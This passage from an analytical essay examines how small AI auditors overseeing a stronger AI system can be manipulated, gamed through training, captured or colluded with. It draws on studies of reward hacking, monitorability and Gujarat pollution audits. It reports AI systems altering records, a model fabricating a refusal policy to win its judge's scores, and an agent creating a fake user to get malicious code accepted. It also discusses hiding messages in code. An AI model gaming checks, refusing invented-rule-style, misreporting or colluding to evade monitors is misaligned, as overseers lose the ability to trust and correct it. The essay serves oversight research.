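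At the software company, a warden's value would depend on where it was used. Suppose the auditor has blocked ten harmful changes and 100 harmless ones in a day, and the large system replies to each block. In the simulations, a warden lowered the success rate of manipulation by about 22 points and that of honest help by about 15. At those rates, using a warden on the replies would stop roughly two harmful changes a day, but would also keep 15 harmless ones blocked that should have passed. If the warden instead commented on all 10,000 changes, the same 15 points would affect almost 1,500 harmless changes. The simulations involved salespeople and job candidates, not software changes, so these numbers are only a rough guide, but they suggest using a warden only for appeals.

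### Selected and altered evidence

A system can also mislead an auditor with true statements. Suppose a sound change passes every test, while a faulty one passes any given test 90% of the time. The auditor sees twenty results, all passes. If the auditor chose the tests itself, a faulty change would pass all twenty only 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, of the time, so this result is about eight times as likely with a sound change as with a faulty one. But if the large system ran fifty tests and handed over only twenty that passed, it could almost always do the same for a faulty change, so the twenty passes would be almost no evidence that the change is sound.

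Resistance to persuasion doesn't help here, because nobody has argued for anything. Even an auditor that knows about the selection can only disregard the results, which leaves it with no evidence. The auditor needs to choose the tests itself, ideally at random, after the large system has submitted the change. The verifier in the sum-check protocol does something similar when it draws numbers that the prover can't predict.

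Altered records are worse than selected ones, since random sampling doesn't help if the sampled entry is false. Wijk and colleagues estimate that the hacking agents had altered entries in about 7% of the transcripts they reviewed. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because the AI scan behind this estimate missed several known cases. All the alterations they found were small experiments and easy to spot. They looked for subtler ones and found none, but a sufficiently good alteration would escape detection. An auditor that works from records therefore depends on someone keeping them where the audited system can't write to them.

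### Written reasoning as evidence

Much of what auditors know about AI agents comes from the reasoning the agents write down as they work. In the case that all the auditors caught in Hall and Thompson's study, for example, o3 had written that its altered scorer would accept every submission. This kind of evidence is getting weaker. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, uses *monitorability* to mean how well people can tell from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. In May 2026, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues warned in *Loss of Oversight* that the foundations of AI oversight were likely to erode unless developers and governments acted. In December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster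 than they had expected.

One such property is that models have needed to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing any working, including ones that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models in the tests had managed only problems that would take about six minutes. Recent models are also better at keeping particular content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI gives no figures for how often models do this in ordinary use, and still considers monitoring useful.

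OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the same two abilities: solving problems without written reasoning and controlling what that reasoning contains. Improvements in a model's basic training tend to increase the first, while reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase the second. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect measures of monitorability, but concludes that they indicate more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

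When a model can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning, a clean transcript is weaker evidence of innocence, though the model isn't necessarily hiding anything. If models that sabotage their work write down the plan 90% of the time, and other models never write one, finding no plan cuts the odds of sabotage to a tenth of what they were. If saboteurs write down the plan only half the time, finding none cuts the odds by half.

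A narrow auditor that reads only code and runs its own tests loses nothing when the large system's written reasoning becomes less informative. It also isn't exposed to the point of view that seems to have influenced METR's analysts. But it misses the help that reasoning can give when each step of a harmful plan looks harmless. For example, a sentence in the large system's reasoning might connect the two debugging-log changes that together leak every password.

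## Optimisation: what happens when the large system is trained against its auditor

An auditor can also fail when the large system isn't trying to deceive it. Suppose the software company trains its large system by rewarding it for every change that the small auditor passes. Most of those changes are good, but the auditor passes a few harmful ones by mistake. The reward is the same either way, so training makes both kinds more common. After enough training, the system may write many changes with a fault that the auditor can't see. The same thing can happen without training if the company asks for many versions of a change and keeps the one that the auditor scores highest. MONA doesn't prevent this, because the system is still rewarded for a step that the auditor wrongly passes.

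### How a small miss rate adds up

Call the share of harmful changes that an auditor passes its miss rate, *m*. If *n* harmful tries are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − (1 − m)ⁿ

If an auditor misses 1 in 1,000 attempts to get past it, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10% after 100 attempts, 63% after 1,000 and 99% after 5,000.

Real tries are rarely independent, because one system's attempts tend to resemble each other. If the auditor is a program that always gives the same verdict on the same input, submitting one change 1,000 times amounts to a single try. Or suppose the auditor passes 10% of harmful changes on one job in a hundred and makes no mistakes on the rest. Its average miss rate is still 1 in 1,000, but 1,000 tries at one randomly chosen job have only about a 1% chance of any success. If that job is one where the auditor makes mistakes, about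 100 of the tries succeed. This is better for a company that fears a single leak, but worse for one that is training on the verdicts, because 100 rewards for the same trick can teach the system that trick thoroughly.

Feedback changes the odds of fooling an auditor more than correlation does, because each success makes similar attempts more common. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) studied which of a judge's flaws a model learns to exploit first. They trained a small language model on mathematics problems, with another AI model as the only judge of its answers. Some judges accepted worthless answers, such as a lone bracket or the words "Thought process:". The researchers multiplied how often the model produced each trick by how often the judge accepted it. With 256 answers per training step, a trick that appears in 4% of answers and works 60% of the time earns about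 six rewards a step, while one that appears in 0.3% of answers and works 90% of the time earns fewer than one.

Twelve of the 36 main runs ended in exploitation. In all 12, the first trick to take over was the one with the highest product, but in six of them it wasn't the trick the judge accepted most often. Testing the auditor alone therefore doesn't show which of its flaws the large system will learn to exploit. Accuracy on normal answers was also a poor guide to whether a judge would be exploited. One judge was 98% accurate on them but was exploited in all three of its runs on hard problems, while the less accurate model it came from was exploited in only one.

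Exploitation happened only on hard problems. The training method compared each answer with seven others to the same problem. Honest answers to hard problems rarely passed, so an accepted trick counted about 2.6 times as much there as on easy problems. However, Lyu and colleagues had planted the tricks in the model's earlier training. Without planting, the model almost never produced them, and no exploitation appeared within 300 steps. A more inventive model, or the same model in a longer run, might find them unaided.

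### The peak and fall of the true score

The classic measurements come from reward models, which predict which of two answers people would prefer. Developers train chatbots to score well on them, so a reward model is in effect an auditor. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied how true quality changes as a chatbot's score rises. Human ratings are expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on its preferences, then optimised a language model against a proxy while tracking both scores.

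They used two methods. *Best-of-n selection* generates *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning changes the model itself. In both cases, *d* measures how far the resulting answers have moved from the original model's. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, which for best-of-n equals log n − (n − 1)/n. The true score R, measured from the original model's average, followed these formulas:

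- best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

α reflects how much optimisation helps at first, and β reflects how quickly the proxy's errors reduce the gain. Under best-of-n, the true score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. Under reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance.

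As an invented example, let α be 1 and β be ¼. Choosing the answer the auditor scores highest out of about 150 raises the true score by 1 point, the most that selection can achieve, but choosing from 24 million gives an answer no better than an unselected one. The proxy score keeps rising throughout, so a company that watched only its auditor's scores would think the system was steadily improving. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n formula on up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

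Larger proxies had a smaller β. Halving β in the example doubles the best achievable gain and moves the peak from 150 answers to 24 million. This is discouraging for small auditors, but all these proxies did the same broad job of predicting preferences, and a small auditor with a much narrower job might do better. A larger language model didn't make the true score peak noticeably sooner, which is mildly encouraging where the capability gap is wide. But Gao and colleagues compared only two language model sizes, and warned that their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately.

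### Language models as judges

A language model might be harder to exploit than a reward model because it can follow written instructions and reason about an answer. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by repeating Gao's design with the 120-billion-parameter model gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge. Every model trained against smaller judges that gave a score straight away ended up exploiting them severely, and making those judges larger only delayed the exploitation.

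When models were trained against judges that had learned to reason from the gold judge's written reasoning, their gold scores kept rising, but one model got high scores by tricking the gold judge. Asked for an essay on habits that lead to success, it claimed that its platform's policy forbade essays, made up the text of that policy, and added a note saying that it had been right to refuse. The gold judge gave such answers high scores even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn against this trick. On a public benchmark with GPT-4.1 as the judge, the same model beat Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of creative-writing comparisons.

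That model had only 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the gold judge. A weak system can learn through training to defeat a much stronger auditor, so making the auditor more capable is not enough.

A stronger auditor does help, though. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and scientific questions, using an AI grader that ticked items on a checklist. A panel of three stronger models, not used in training, checked the grader's work. With a weak grader on the medical questions, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of newly ticked items early in training and 65% by the end. With a strong grader, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. Even with the strong grader, judges that saw the checklist preferred the trained model's answers, while judges that didn't see it preferred the original model's. Training had made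 the answers more complete but less accurate and less concise, and no grader could fix this because the gap was in what the checklist specified.

Real judges have many overlapping biases, so Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted one bias at a time in the judge, such as a bonus for answers that praise themselves. The model learned to exploit the bias in six of eight settings, starting between step 68 and step 478. It tended to start sooner when the rewarded habit was already correlated with good answers. On a health benchmark, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without the self-praise bonus, and 36.1 after training with it.

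A system can exploit its judge without breaking any rule. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automatic optimiser that raised its scores by phrasing every explanation in the technical terms the judge favoured.

All this evidence comes from judges with fairly broad jobs. The most encouraging result for narrow auditors is from Lyu and colleagues, who tested xVerify, a specialised half-billion-parameter model that compares an answer with the correct one. It almost never accepted a trick, and no training run exploited it. A general model seventy times its size accepted a lone bracket as a correct answer on 85% of problems. However, another specialised verifier was among the most exploited judges, so specialising isn't enough by itself. xVerify was also given the correct answer, which the software company's auditor will never have.

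### When a score turns against its purpose

In Gao's formulas, the true score eventually falls below its starting point, so optimisation ends up doing harm. Whether this happens depends on the auditor's errors, and an imperfect auditor doesn't always cause it. For example, if true quality and the auditor's error are independent and follow bell curves with equal variance, half of every gain in the auditor's score is a gain in true quality, however hard anyone optimises.

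Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) draws on recent mathematical work to describe when this happens. The outcome seems to depend on whether extreme errors by the auditor are more common than work of extreme quality. If they are, the highest-scoring work consists increasingly of the auditor's largest mistakes, and further optimisation can become useless or harmful. Otherwise, optimisation stays useful. The proofs cover only particular families of distributions.

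For selection to do worse than no selection at all, the auditor must also overrate bad work more than good work. If its errors are independent of quality, good work is always at least as likely as bad work to reach the cut-off, so picking high-scoring work can at worst leave average quality unchanged. An auditor of software could plausibly overrate bad work in this way, since a change that disables its tests could get a perfect score because of the harm it does.

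Maier and colleagues think the harmful case is a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because people can't write down everything they want and training may sacrifice whatever they leave out. They also argue that nobody can find the breaking point in advance, and call for a limit on optimisation. The second argument seems stronger. Not knowing how common extreme errors are is a good reason for caution, but it isn't evidence that they are common.

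Christiano, who invented the method of training AI on human ratings, is more worried. In *'Sock puppets'*, Field (2026) quotes him telling a Toronto audience in November 2026 that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Training rewards a high score rather than real help, and in Field's paraphrase, AI systems are learning to game the grading. Christiano's example was a Claude agent that posted malicious code during a safety test, then created a fake user to persuade the human maintainer to accept it. In *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, Gibbs (2026) reports his claim that systems already adjust to what they think an evaluator is looking for.

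The fake user is deliberate manipulation, which goes well beyond repeating a habit that happened to earn rewards, but such a habit could lead to it. A system that faces many graders, each with different flaws, might do best by learning to work out what any grader will accept. In *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) summarises Christiano's view that better graders will help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control.

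### Keeping an auditor out of the training

One reply is to use a *held-out auditor*, whose verdicts nobody uses to train or select the audited system. The panel in Mahmoud and colleagues' study was a held-out auditor, and it exposed credit the training grader had wrongly given, which the grader's scores did not reveal. The software company could let one auditor block changes and give feedback, while another checks a sample and reports only to people.

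The drawback is that the company can't use the held-out auditor's verdicts to fix the problems it finds, because training would then start to exploit that auditor's flaws too. Selection can have the same effect without training. Suppose the company discards each version of its large system that the held-out auditor rejects, then trains another. If every version is harmful and the auditor misses 5% of them, there is a 64% chance that at least one of the first twenty will pass.

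A held-out auditor must also have different flaws from the one used in training. Liu's gold judge gave no rewards directly, but the training judges had learned to imitate it, so whatever fooled them was likely to fool it. GPT-4.1 had no such connection, but similar tricks still fooled it.

### Fewer tries, retraining and extra auditors

The company could also limit how many times the system can submit a change. If the auditor misses 1 in 1,000 harmful changes, a limit of ten tries keeps the chance of it approving one to about 1%, but some honest changes need more than ten revisions. The limit also has to apply to the total across all changes, because a system that submits ten different harmful changes a day makes 1,000 tries in 100 days without revising any of them.

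Stopping training early also gives up real improvement. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) found that the best achievable improvement grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million would therefore allow only about 40% more improvement before the true score starts to fall.

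Giving less informative feedback takes fewer resources. *AgentTune* (2026), a training system for AI agents, picks the judge's instructions at random each time so that a model can't adapt to one wording. This wouldn't stop a trick that works under every wording, as the invented policy seemed to.

Regular retraining lets the auditor learn from the system's latest tricks. Gao and colleagues estimated that splitting reinforcement learning into *k* rounds, with a new reward model for each, would add

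βd log k

to the true score. Going from one round to ten would add as much as going from ten to a hundred, and every round needs fresh labels from someone who can recognise the new faults. The estimate also assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that retrained judges resisted the empty answers that had fooled earlier ones, but resisting known tricks is easier than resisting the next ones. When Lyu and colleagues blocked the leading trick in two of their runs, another took over after a delay of only 10 or 20 steps. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a reward model that trains on the agent's current behaviour, but still considers robustness under sustained training an open problem. More generally, penalising a system for what a monitor sees can teach it to conceal the behaviour instead of stopping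 it.

Using several auditors can help a great deal if they make different mistakes. If two independent auditors each miss 1 in 1,000 harmful changes, both will miss the same one only about once in a million, and the chance that at least one of 1,000 tries gets past both is about 0.1%. But if the second auditor misses half of what the first one misses, that chance is 39%. A second auditor also adds false alarms. If each auditor wrongly flags a different 1% of harmless changes, the pair blocks about 200 of them a day instead of 100.

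## Capture: who gains from a lenient verdict

The software company also has to decide how strict its auditors should be, and the people who want them to be lenient usually have some say in the decision. This can lead to capture, a lasting bias toward leniency, even without a clever argument or a hidden fault. Economists have studied the same problem among human inspectors since the 1970s.

### When an honest report pays

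Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985) models three parties. A principal wants good work, an agent does it, and a supervisor sees how well the agent did and reports to the principal. In Tirole's example, a worker makes pieces, some of them faulty, and a production engineer inspects a sample. The owner sees only that the pieces arrived and so depends on the engineer's count of faulty ones.

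If the engineer and the worker can't make private deals, the owner can pay the engineer a flat salary and base the worker's pay on the engineer's count of faults, since the engineer gains nothing by lying. Private deals ruin this arrangement. A bad report costs the worker money and the engineer loses nothing by leaving out faults, so the two can hide the faults and split what the worker saves. In this example, the owner learns nothing from the engineer and has no reason to hire one.

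Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, applied the model to regulators and added a cost to private deals. To give a regulator a benefit worth $1, a firm has to spend $(1 + λ), because a bribe carries legal risk and a favour is worth less to the regulator than cash. If a bad report would cost the firm Δ, the most it can profitably deliver is Δ/(1 + λ). Let *w* be the supervisor's reward for reporting a fault, compared with staying silent. Honest reporting pays when

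w > Δ / (1 + λ)

Suppose a bad report costs the worker $1,000 and λ is 0.25. The worker can offer the engineer up to $800, so a flat salary would not prevent a deal, but a bonus of $900 for each bad batch reported would. The owner could instead make private deals harder. Raising λ to 4 would cut the best offer to $200. Or the owner could reduce the worker's penalty to $200, which would lower the best offer to $160 but give the worker less reason to avoid faults. Laffont and Tirole concluded that organisations respond to the threat of capture by lowering the stakes in this way.

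The owner can also check the checker. If somebody repeats a share *q* of the inspections, and the engineer loses *L* when a repeat exposes a false report, the condition becomes

w + qL > Δ / (1 + λ)

With one inspection in five repeated and no bonus, the engineer refuses the $800 offer if getting caught costs more than $4,000.

At the software company, Δ depends on what happens after the auditor blocks a change. The large system gains little from a lenient auditor if it only has to revise the change, but it gains a lot if a block could lead the company to retrain or replace it.

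### Why large rewards cause false alarms

Raising *w* creates a different kind of corruption. Polinsky and Shavell (2001), in *Corruption and optimal law enforcement*, note that rewards for reporting violations also give enforcers a reason to frame innocent people, or to demand money for not framing them. Both weaken deterrence. If offenders expect to lose $1,000 in fines and innocent people expect to lose $200 to dishonest enforcers, breaking the law costs only $800 extra. The best reward therefore balances these abuses against bribery, and may be low enough to leave some bribery in place. Khalil, Lawarree and Yun (2010), in *Bribery versus extortion*, agree that tolerating bribery can be the best policy, but find that tolerating extortion never is, because extortion punishes someone who behaved well, while a bribe at least costs the wrongdoer something.

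An AI auditor could raise too many alarms without any dishonesty. Suppose its training gives *R* points for flagging a harmful change and takes away *C* points for flagging a harmless one, while passing a change earns nothing. If the auditor puts probability *p* on harm, flagging has the higher expected score when

p > C / (R + C)

If the reward for a correct flag equals the penalty for a false alarm, an auditor that maximizes its expected reward flags whatever is more likely harmful than not. If the reward is 99 times the penalty, it flags anything with more than a 1% chance of being harmful, and about 99 in 100 alarms near that threshold are false.

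The problem is much smaller when a supervisor can hide evidence but can't invent it. The principal can then reward only findings that come with proof, which honest agents have no reason to fear. This approach suits a narrow auditor. The company could reward the auditor for blocking a change only if it supplies a test that anyone can rerun and that shows the change sending a password outside. But the auditor would then have no incentive to raise a well-founded suspicion that no test can confirm.

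### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to make auditors honest comes from factories. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required certain polluting plants to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm, which the plant chose and paid. Audit teams needed fresh certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running, and a firm could lose its certification for a false report. Even so, some auditors presumably skipped measurements, since plants that disclosed their audit fees reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500), when proper measurements at a textile plant would have cost about 40,000.

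Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to test a different arrangement. Their sample was 473 plants around two cities, and a random half came under new rules for two years:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
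- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the repeats, from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

Late in the second year, the researchers also repeated readings at plants under the old rules, where the auditors didn't expect it. These auditors had reported 7% of plants over the legal limit for airborne particles, but 59% were over it in the repeat readings. The auditors' figures also clustered suspiciously just below the limit, with 73% between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19% of the repeats. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

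The new rules cut these false reports by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported higher pollution under the new ones, so better auditors don't explain the change. Some false reporting continued, since 39% of particle readings taken under the new rules still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of repeat readings.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules also polluted less than the others, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The fall was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants. Air pollution showed no clear change, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. How the regulator enforced the limits probably explains this pattern. It threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities over 70% of the time when its inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit,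 but less than 10% of the time when readings were below one and a half times the limit. Honest audits seem to have changed plants' behaviour only where the regulator was likely to act on them.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes together and had too few plants to test each one separately, so they couldn't measure how much each contributed. They do have some evidence on accuracy pay, because it started a year after the other changes. Reported pollution at the plants under the new rules had been falling, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when accuracy pay began. But this was a comparison over time, without random assignment, so something else that changed at the same time could have caused the jump.

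They also argue that the parts depend on each other, which fits the honesty condition. A flat fee from a central pool leaves *w* at zero, so without repeat readings a plant could still pay for silence. Repeat readings add *qL*, but if plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would keep bringing in business. Accuracy pay raises *w*, and unlike a bounty for violations, it gives auditors no reason to exaggerate.

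Gujarat began assigning auditors at random across the state in 2015. Software now makes the assignments, so neither auditors nor officials can choose who audits a plant, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from J-PAL, the four researchers' own research network. The case study also says that air and water pollution fell by 28% in the experiment, but the experiment showed no clear effect on air pollution. The test was also short, at two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the effect could weaken over time, for example if the people repeating the readings began to collude with the auditors.

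### What takes the place of money

*Who Audits the Auditors?* compares AI auditors with human auditors in Gujarat. It proposes that context could influence an AI auditor, which has no bank account, in the way money influences a human one. This context consists of which facts the auditor receives, which ones stand out, and what counts as success. Much of this is manipulation rather than capture, because capture requires something that lasts from case to case.

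Even for human regulators, the inducement to be lenient often isn't cash. Laffont and Tirole list the hope of a later job in the industry, friendly relations with its staff, and the industry's willingness not to criticise the agency in public. An AI auditor could face rough equivalents of all three, though the evidence for this so far comes more from how companies build auditors than from experiments.

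An auditor's training score is the closest thing it has to a wage, and it causes trouble when the audited side decides which verdicts count as correct. Suppose the software company retrains its auditor on appeals, treating every block that engineers overturn as a mistake. Engineers complain about harmless changes that the auditor blocked, but nobody complains about harmful ones that it passed. An auditor with a 1% false-positive rate could get 100 corrections a day that push it towards leniency and hardly any that push it towards strictness. Myopia doesn't prevent this, since each correction concerns the score for one case. A narrow auditor is also vulnerable if it learns. A hand-written rule has no score to distort, although the same complaints could lead somebody to rewrite it.

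Training on people's ratings could also make an auditor lenient, though more indirectly. People tend to like being agreed with, so a chat model trained on their ratings may learn a habit of agreeing. An auditor fine-tuned from that model might keep the habit, but a small auditor trained only on planted faults would never have learned it.

Human regulators can drift in a similar way. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, describe "cognitive capture", where regulators who deal with an industry for years come to share its outlook without noticing. Agencies respond by rotating staff. An AI auditor is much easier to rotate, since the company can start a fresh copy for every change. This clears whatever built up in the auditor's memory, but it doesn't remove a bias from training, which every copy shares.

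A small program that can't foresee being replaced, or a myopic auditor that doesn't care, wouldn't be swayed by a wish to stay in service. In Gujarat, auditors who lied risked losing future work, but that threat wouldn't deter a myopic auditor. Repeat checks would influence it only if the result arrived in time to change its score for the current case. A dishonest auditor is also harder to exclude when it is software because, as Idowu and colleagues point out, a developer can alter a penalised model slightly and redeploy it with a clean record.

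Making an auditor narrow or myopic doesn't end its dependence on the developer for data and computing power. If the auditor runs on the developer's machines and reads the developer's logs, the developer can make even a strict auditor less effective, whatever its motives, by giving it incomplete logs or too little computing time. Small size helps a little, because an outside body could afford to run the auditor on its own hardware, but it would still need the developer's logs.

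### Choosing and tuning the auditor

A tilt can also arise when nobody tempts any auditor at all. Suppose the company tries out two:

| | Strict auditor | Lenient auditor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful changes missed each day | 1 | 4 |
| Harmless changes blocked each day | 100 | 20 |

If each wrongly blocked change wastes an hour of an engineer's time, at $100 an hour, the strict auditor costs $8,000 a day more in delays and stops three more harmful changes. It is worth the extra cost if a harmful change does more than about $2,700 of damage on average. If the average is $20,000, the strict auditor prevents an extra $60,000 of damage a day.

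But the company may bear only a tenth of that damage, while its customers bear the rest. Its own saving would then be $6,000 a day, less than the $8,000, so it keeps the lenient auditor.

A company that bore all the damage could still choose badly, because delays show up immediately and leaks may not. Over a trial of 20 working days, the lenient auditor would miss 80 harmful changes. If each had a one in a hundred chance of coming to light during the trial, there would be a 45% chance that none did. In that case, the company would have saved 1,600 hours of work and seen no harm.

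Both auditors could still be incorruptible in the strict sense, because the stakes have influenced only which of them gives the verdicts. Making an auditor narrower or more myopic can't prevent this, because the company, not the auditor, has the incentive.

Tuning has the same effect in smaller steps. Many auditors produce a score, and somebody decides how high it must be before the auditor blocks a change. After a week of complaints, raising the cut-off a little looks reasonable, and so does raising it again a month later. Tirole predicted that organisations worried about deals between supervisors and agents would rely on impersonal rules, which leave the supervisor less discretion to sell. A narrow auditor with a fixed rule has almost no discretion. But whoever sets the rule still does, and at an AI company that is often the developer of the audited system.

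### Who pays for credit ratings

Credit-rating agencies grade how likely borrowers are to repay, and the borrowers usually pay for the grades. In 1974, the agency S&P switched from charging investors to charging borrowers. *Ratings Quality and Borrowing Choice*, an article in the *Journal of Finance*, cites a finding by Jiang, Stanford and Xie that S&P's ratings of companies became more favourable after the switch.

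Baghai and Becker (2018), in *Non-Rating Revenue and Conflicts of Interest*, used new Indian disclosure rules to identify issuers that bought other services, such as consulting, from the agencies that rated them. These agencies rated the issuers about 0.3 notches (steps on the rating scale) higher than other agencies did, and the gap grew with the fees. The issuers also defaulted more often than others with the same rating, so they don't seem to have deserved the higher ratings. An agency can apparently be more accurate when its sales side has less influence. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of one agency whose internal surveillance team judged complex debt products more accurately than its business-oriented ratings team.

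Charging investors instead doesn't reliably prevent lenient ratings. Qin and Zhou (2025), in *Are investor-paid credit ratings superior?*, compared three issuer-paid agencies with Egan-Jones, which investors pay, and found that neither payment model consistently produced stricter or more accurate ratings. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch, also issuer-paid, was less strict and no more accurate. Fazeli (2022), in *Conflict of Interest in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, argues that regulation can inflate ratings even when investors pay. For instance, if a fund is allowed to hold only highly rated bonds, its managers may want a high rating as much as the borrower does. Lee et al. (2021) report that issuer-paid agencies defend their model on the grounds that issuers show them private information, which makes their ratings more accurate.

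Both complications could apply to AI. A customer who pays for an audit of a developer's system may also be in a hurry to use the system, and a developer that pays may give the auditor access to logs that an outsider wouldn't see. The ratings evidence is weaker than Gujarat's because it comes from comparing agencies that differ in many ways. Even at face value, it doesn't contradict the Gujarat experiment, because making investors pay changes who funds the auditor, while Gujarat also changed who chose the auditor and whether anyone repeated the work.

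### What makes a developer want a strict auditor

A plant in Gujarat gained nothing from an honest audit, because its pollution mostly harmed other people. The software company has an interest in an auditor that catches leaks, since some of the passwords at risk are its own, provided it can see how many leaks the auditor misses. But when a regulator relies on the same auditor to decide whether the company may launch a product, the company becomes the audited party and a lenient verdict is worth money to it.

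Reputation gives auditors some reason to be strict. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors in Gujarat with a reputation for accuracy could charge more, and they expect the effect to be stronger in markets with few auditors. But they say recent American experience suggests that reporting doesn't stay reliable without regulatory oversight, even in very concentrated markets. The incentive also depends on mistakes being discovered. A default exposes an inflated credit rating, but a hidden fault in software may go unnoticed for years.

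Liability acts on the developer directly. In the example of the two auditors, the company would prefer the strict one if it bore more than about 13% of the damage. The effect depends heavily on what triggers the payment. If the company pays when a leak harms someone, catching the leak first saves it money. If it pays a fine whenever its auditor reports a fault, the fine adds to Δ, and a lenient auditor becomes more valuable to the company.

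## Collusion: when auditor and audited system cooperate

An auditor may collude with the large system it audits even if the company wanted a strict auditor. It recognises a harmful change and passes it anyway, because the two systems are working towards something the company doesn't want. Making the auditor better at spotting faults doesn't help, since it already knows what the change does. Adding more auditors helps only if the new ones don't collude too.

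Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* that designers can readily prevent collusion. Yudkowsky and Soares think AI systems smart enough to matter will probably collude whatever the designers do.

### Drexler's conditions

Drexler's argument concerns "oracles", AI systems that answer questions, and it doesn't assume that any of them is trustworthy. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, which reprints the argument, lists conditions that help collusion and matching conditions that disrupt it, to show what would make collusion a losing strategy for even the most self-interested superintelligence. The last column of the table applies the conditions that disrupt collusion to the software company.

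| | Helps collusion | Disrupts collusion | At the software company |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number | Few actors | Many actors | Several auditors check each change |
| One defector | Collusion survives | Collusion fails unless everyone joins | Any auditor can block a change |
| Similarity | Shared histories and objectives | Different histories, opposed objectives | Auditors come from different developers and earn rewards for finding faults |
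| Communication | Free between any pair | Only through limited channels | Auditors see the code and return only a verdict |
| Timing | Repeated decisions that others can observe | Single decisions, mostly hidden | A fresh copy judges each change |
| Knowledge | Everyone knows the circumstances | Actors lack this shared knowledge | Auditors don't know who else is checking |

Drexler adds that developers have practical reasons, apart from preventing collusion, to choose the conditions that disrupt it. For example, competing systems give better answers, and a fixed model that treats each problem afresh gives more stable answers.

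The conditions are not equally strong, and some depend on others. For example, having many auditors does little unless they decide independently. If a scheme needs all twenty auditors, and each independently has a 90% chance of joining, it succeeds about 12% of the time. But if the twenty are copies of one model, they will probably all decide the same way, and the chance of success stays near 90%.

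How much one honest auditor matters depends on the voting rule. Suppose there are five auditors, each with an independent 50% chance of colluding. If the majority decides, the colluders can get a change approved half the time. If any auditor can block a change, they can do so only one time in 32. However, giving each auditor a veto leads to more false alarms, as adding an auditor does.

Two AI systems can gain by colluding even if their objectives are entirely different. For example, each might achieve more of its own objective with half of the company's computers than with none. Neither can gain this way only if any gain for one system is a loss for the other, and it is hard to train systems to have goals that are opposed like this.

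Limiting communication is difficult because the auditor has to read something the large system wrote. Code can carry a message in its variable names or in the order of its lines. The company could have an ordinary program rename the variables and strip the comments, which would remove the easiest places to hide a message. But some cooperation needs no message. The copies in the button game, for example, can cooperate because they reason alike.

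Knowledge is probably easiest to withhold from a narrow auditor. A general model is trained on a great deal of writing about AI, including arguments about whether AI systems should cooperate against people, while a small classifier might be trained only on code changes.

### What the auditor stands to gain

In *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare such AIs to a city of sociopaths nominally governed by a few children. The children keep a chest of treasure to reward anyone who informs on a plot. This works only until the sociopaths can take the chest.

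A simple calculation shows where this argument and Drexler's diverge. Suppose an honest report earns the auditor *r*. Silence earns it *G* if the scheme succeeds and costs it *L* if the scheme fails, and the auditor thinks success has probability *p*. Silence has the higher expected value when

pG − (1 − p)L > r

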